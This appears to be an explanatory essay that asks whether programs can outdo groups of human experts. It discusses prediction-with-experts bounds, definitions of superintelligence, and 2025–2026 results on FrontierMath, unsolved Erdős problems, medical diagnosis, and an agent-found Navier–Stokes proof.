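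Language models have a similar division. A programmer can write the code that defines and trains a small one in several hundred lines, while the finished model may contain billions of learned numbers. But people can have short code without understanding why it works. A short program can also be hard to find. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the rules for growing a human brain, and trying every program of even a few hundred bits is infeasible.

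### What test scores can reveal

In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that people who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, and he concluded that people differ in a single general ability.

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that many separate abilities could produce the same pattern of correlations between test scores. Suppose there are 100 unrelated small skills, all equally important, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests will then share about 25 skills, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5, even though no general ability exists. Models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others, and this too could come from either one general ability or many overlapping skills.

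Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that researchers can yet measure machine cognition properly. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell calls AI an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms. If so, a test of how people think may measure something different in a model. Mitchell proposes adapting the methods that psychologists use on babies and animals, who can't explain their reasoning either.

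These doubts affect any attempt to infer from a model's successes what kind of thing intelligence is. The successes themselves still stand, since a correct proof is correct however a model found it.

Mitchell's cautionary example is a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst changed one condition at a time and found that the horse did well only when it could see someone who knew the answer, because it was reacting to tiny, unintended movements. Researchers can test a neural network in the same way, for example by disabling parts of it and recording which abilities fail together. If reasoning about space and reasoning about numbers always failed together, that would suggest shared machinery. If they failed separately, the result would be harder to interpret, because Jonas and Kording's experiment on a chip showed that a part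 whose loss stops only one task needn't be specialised for that task.

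## Can one program outdo the combined knowledge of many experts?

Whether intelligence is one ability or many, researchers can test whether a program does better than a group of experts. In prediction, a simple program can be mathematically guaranteed to do almost as well as the best of 1,024 experts, even if it has no information about the subject or which expert is best. But the best expert may know much less than the whole group.

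### Matching the best expert

In the mathematics of prediction with expert advice, an "expert" is anything that gives each possible outcome a probability before the event, such as a doctor, a weather model or somebody guessing. Suppose 1,024 experts forecast the same sequence of events. A Bayesian mixture starts by giving each expert a weight of 1/1,024. As with the values of p in the coin example, it averages the experts' forecasts by weight and updates the weights after every event.

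Let P be the probability that a forecaster gave to everything that happened, from the first event to the last. Then:

P(mixture) = [P(expert 1) + … + P(expert 1,024)] / 1,024 ≥ P(best expert) / 1,024

mixture's log loss ≤ best expert's log loss + log₂ 1,024 = best expert's log loss + 10 bits

The first line holds because none of the terms in the sum is negative. The second follows from taking the negative logarithm of both sides. The same argument, with programs in place of experts, limits the errors of Solomonoff induction.

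The 10 bits are the total however long the sequence is, so over 10,000 events they average a thousandth of a bit per event. With a million experts, the total rises only to about 20 bits. The proof needs no assumptions about where the events come from or whether the experts are competent, so the result holds even if 1,023 of the original 1,024 experts are lying.

The same sum also limits how well a plain mixture can predict. An average is never larger than its largest term, so the mixture's total log loss can equal the best expert's but never be lower.

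### Two experts who each know half

Suppose there are 100 events, each as unpredictable as a coin flip to anyone without inside knowledge. Anna knows the outcomes of the odd-numbered events and Ben knows the outcomes of the even-numbered ones. Each is certain about 50 events and loses 50 bits by guessing the other 50.

Their mixture also loses 50 bits. On the first event Anna is certain and Ben isn't, so the mixture gives the right outcome a probability of 3/4, and Anna's weight rises from 1/2 to 2/3. On the second event Ben is certain and Anna has to guess. Because Anna now has the larger weight, the mixture gives the right outcome a probability of only 2/3, and the weights become equal again. The two losses, 0.42 and 0.58 bits, add up to exactly 1 bit, and this pattern repeats 49 more times.

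Here learning from experience makes the program's predictions worse. If it kept the weights equal throughout, it would give the right outcome a probability of 3/4 every time and lose only 41.5 bits. Somebody who asked Anna about the odd events and Ben about the even ones would lose nothing.

A mixture over all programs can do much better, because one of those programs is the rule "use Anna's forecast for odd events and Ben's for even ones". If that rule takes 15 bits to write, the mixture loses at most 15 bits, even over a million events. Another short rule, "believe whoever is certain", works even when the two kinds of event come in no particular order, as long as neither expert is ever certain and wrong.

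These rules are short only because they can rely on Anna and Ben. A program without access to them would have to contain the outcomes itself, which takes 100 bits for 100 coin flips, so it would gain nothing. A short program can pool expert knowledge, but by Ebtekar and colleagues' argument it can't create that knowledge from nothing, so somebody has to supply it.

Sometimes the experts' forecasts aren't enough either. Suppose each event happens exactly when two hidden random binary digits match, and Anna sees only the first digit and Ben only the second. Each can only say 50%, so no way of combining their forecasts beats guessing. Yet the two digits together determine every outcome, so Anna and Ben could predict perfectly if they shared the digits themselves. A lot of expertise is probably like this. One specialist may know that a drug lowers some chemical in the blood, and another that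 a shortage of the chemical causes a rash, but neither would predict the rash in a patient who takes the drug.

The guarantee also applies only to prediction, where every outcome shows how well each expert did. By contrast, a hospital that follows one surgeon's plan doesn't find out how another surgeon's plan would have gone.

### How high to set the bar

Beating one expert is therefore much easier than beating everything a group of experts could do together. Genewein and colleagues use the harder comparison to define superintelligence. The system has to beat tens of thousands of coordinated experts who have ten years and the technology of 2010. With 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 person-years of work, which the machine should outdo in about one year. It has to beat the best result the experts could achieve by any means, whether through one brilliant member or a team of the ideal size.

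The machine also has to outdo the experts in almost every field that people care about. This excludes AlphaFold and the Go programs, which are each superhuman at only one thing. A machine that performed at expert level in every field, but no higher, would fall between Genewein and colleagues' definitions of human-level AI and superintelligence.

Without a restriction like the one to 2010 technology, the standard would keep rising as AI improved, because experts can use AI as a tool. A new model that raises the machines' score also raises the score of mathematicians who use it. In the extreme case, the experts could match any machine by building it and then asking it the question. Genewein and colleagues think ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to build such a machine.

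Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition without a date, under which a system would count as superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it no longer improved the results. This bar is higher, possibly much higher, because people may keep extending their own abilities with AI for a long time. The researchers rejected this definition partly because it could wrongly suggest that people would have no role left. Someone would still have to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile.

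Nobody can run either test as written. Actual contests have been much smaller, and most pitted a machine against people working alone or in small teams.

### Eight teams of mathematicians

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports a combined score for all the human teams in a 2025 competition against o4-mini, an OpenAI model that was then the strongest on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. About forty people took part at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including exceptional undergraduates and specialists in particular fields. They worked in eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could use the internet but not generative AI.

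The teams solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, with an average of 19%. The model o4-mini solved 5 problems, or 22%, which was better than the average team. But the teams together solved 8 problems, or 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved. Those 8 included all 5 that o4-mini solved.

The combined score favors the humans in one respect, since they had eight attempts at each problem and the model had one. But no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects, and people might have improved a lot with more time. Counting what separate teams solved also doesn't show what forty people could solve if they talked to one another, just as combining Anna's and Ben's forecasts doesn't combine what they know.

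The whole benchmark has a different mix of difficulty, so Epoch AI adjusted the human results and estimated that the average team would score 30% on it and all teams combined would score 52%. These estimates are rough. The same adjustment gives o4-mini 37%, about twice its real score of 19%.

By 2026 the best models had far exceeded all of these numbers. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the first three difficulty levels, which were used in the human contest, and 88% on a fourth, harder level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 97.6% on the fourth level, which would correspond to 40 correct answers out of 41.

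The old and new scores aren't strictly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and some of those errors may have lowered the human teams' scores too. Still, if Epoch AI repeated the contest today, a single model would very probably beat all eight teams combined.

Expert mathematicians wrote and checked every FrontierMath problem, and a typical one takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours. Given enough time, these mathematicians could together answer the whole set. A near-perfect score would therefore show that one program can match many specialists, each in their own field, which no single person can do, but it wouldn't show that the program can outdo all of them combined.

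### Problems that no expert has solved

Unsolved problems can show whether a program outdoes the combined knowledge of many experts. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom picked 68 problems he considered significant and difficult from those posed by Paul Erdős. All were unsolved in August 2026. Each of five models got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof that a computer could check.

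A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of them and the other models solved none. Extra attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000 because nearly all of them failed.

Requiring a checkable proof makes the task harder. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in the year, its proof was 18 pages long, and the version for computers ran to 1.2 million lines.

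One program solved those five problems, which the world's mathematicians had not. Its failure on the other 63 isn't evidence that the experts are better, since they haven't solved them either. But it does show that in September 2026 a model that had solved nearly all of FrontierMath still couldn't solve most of the important open problems, at least on a budget of a few hundred dollars.

### A simulated panel against single doctors

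The gap between machine and human was wider in Microsoft's study of medical diagnosis, published in *Science* in October 2026. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* introduced the study's test, which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. A doctor or a program starts with a short summary of the case and has to ask for every further detail or test result. A separate language model reveals only what is requested. The test measures the cost of the examinations as well as the accuracy of the final diagnosis.

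Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has language models play a panel of physicians who suggest diagnoses, choose tests and challenge one another. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right in 83% of these cases. General physicians were right in 36% when they could consult textbooks and the internet, and in 22% when they couldn't. On more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

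The physicians were generalists, and each worked alone. In a real hospital, cases this hard go to specialists or to a team. The study compared a simulated panel with single doctors, so it provides no evidence about how a real panel would perform. Doctors had also eventually diagnosed every journal case, so in that sense the profession as a whole had already solved them all.

Much of the system's advantage came from the strength of the underlying models, and the panel added some more. EconoTimes points out in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) that the simulation didn't establish any effect on patients.

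### Ten thousand agents and a 90-year-old problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians couldn't determine whether these equations allow a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

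OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its agents, which all ran on an unreleased model, found the proof:

1. On 1 September, staff set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. For Navier–Stokes, some groups had to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others had to prove that it can break down.
2. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents settled a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity.
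3. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights and pass them between groups.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put it into checkable form and verify it.

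The agents working on the problem sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, roughly 13 million per agent. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time human work. That is far less than the 200,000 years in Genewein and colleagues' definition. On this one problem, the agents did better than a research field had in decades. But mathematicians had never put tens of thousands of coordinated experts on it, so nobody knows what such a group would have achieved.

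Earlier human ideas also helped. According to Scientific American, most experts considered the outside force unimportant and usually left it out of the problem. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa realised that it might make the equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic took up their approach with the help of language models, and on 15 August 2026 they proved that the Euler equations can break down under an outside force.

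Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports a dispute over credit. Buckmaster says OpenAI first set its agents on the problem after information about Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished work had reached the company. OpenAI's use of an outside force looked suspicious to Buckmaster, who knew of almost nobody else trying that approach. But Buckmaster accuses nobody and doesn't claim to know how the model found its proof. OpenAI says it started after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and only later realised the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair released it. It also says its proofs are very different from theirs, and that its Euler result needs no outside force. OpenAI acknowledges that the pair solved the forced Euler problem first.

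In its announcement, OpenAI said it was unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but didn't rule it out. Buckmaster says OpenAI didn't answer a question about whether it had trained the model on the pair's sessions.

The dispute affects how much credit the machines deserve. If the method reached OpenAI through people, part of the credit belongs to the experts. Even a rumour is useful, because it suggests that a problem people have failed to solve for decades can now be solved.

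Buckmaster and Alpöge's work is a good example of how the standard changes. Their progress was slow for most of a year, but Buckmaster now thinks a mathematician working with a language model can do all of it in a month.

### Do many copies count as one program?

Genewein and colleagues count a collective of millions of instances as a single system, which seems reasonable when the opponent is also a large group. The instances run the same code, and people can copy one along with everything it remembers. Identical copies can also share what they learn by averaging the changes that training makes to each of them, whereas human experts have to explain things to one another.

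But copies may add less to a group than people do. Suppose two experts each solve 20% of a set of problems. If their successes are independent, they solve 36% between them, but if they always solve the same problems, they solve only 20%. In Epoch AI's contest, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same 5 problems as o4-mini, so a second model from a different company added nothing. When Epoch AI combined the eight human teams' answers, the score was nearly double the teams' average. The contest had only 23 problems, so this could be partly chance, but it may explain why OpenAI's staff pushed their agents towards different approaches.

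Calling the Navier–Stokes system "one program" also leaves out those staff, who chose the problems, decided where to concentrate the agents and arranged for groups to exchange ideas. They did far less of the work than the agents, but the experiment doesn't show what the agents would have done without them.

### Pooling experts or surpassing them

All these models learned from text written by experts, so their success might come from pooling what experts know. In the example of Anna and Ben, anyone who combined their knowledge would beat both of them without discovering anything new. FrontierMath covers more fields than any one mathematician can follow, so a program that had read widely in all of them would have a large advantage over any small team. Hanson's side of his debate with Yudkowsky looks stronger here, because accumulated human knowledge clearly mattered.

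A proof of an open problem goes beyond experts' pooled knowledge in the ordinary sense, because no expert had it. Under Ebtekar and colleagues' theory, though, the proof contains no new information, because it follows from axioms and definitions that mathematicians already had. They hadn't done the thinking needed to find it. A machine can therefore surpass every mathematician without new data, by doing more or better computation. But if the cause of a disease doesn't follow from anything people have recorded, a machine can't find it by computation alone, and a person or machine would have to run experiments.

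None of these systems came from a theory of intelligence alone. The models came from the same mixture of calculus, experiment and scale as other large language models, and MAI-DxO's designers copied the way doctors consult one another. These contests are good evidence that programs can outdo groups of experts at particular tasks, but they don't show that a program derived from a compact theory would do so.

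### Superhuman at some things

Genewein and colleagues' definition requires superiority in virtually every field, and current models are very uneven. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on Epoch's index of mathematical ability but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on the equivalent index for software engineering, by 164 points to 167. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 57% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of academic knowledge on which Fable 5.1 scored 65%, and 41% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. Percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable, and 41% could still be better than most people would manage. But a model can nearly complete one expert benchmark and still have a lot of room to improve on another.

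Results can also depend on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out how to act in unfamiliar interactive environments. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that Astra achieved that score with the benchmark's standard set-up. With OpenAI's own set-up, which changed two settings, the same model scored 99.9%.
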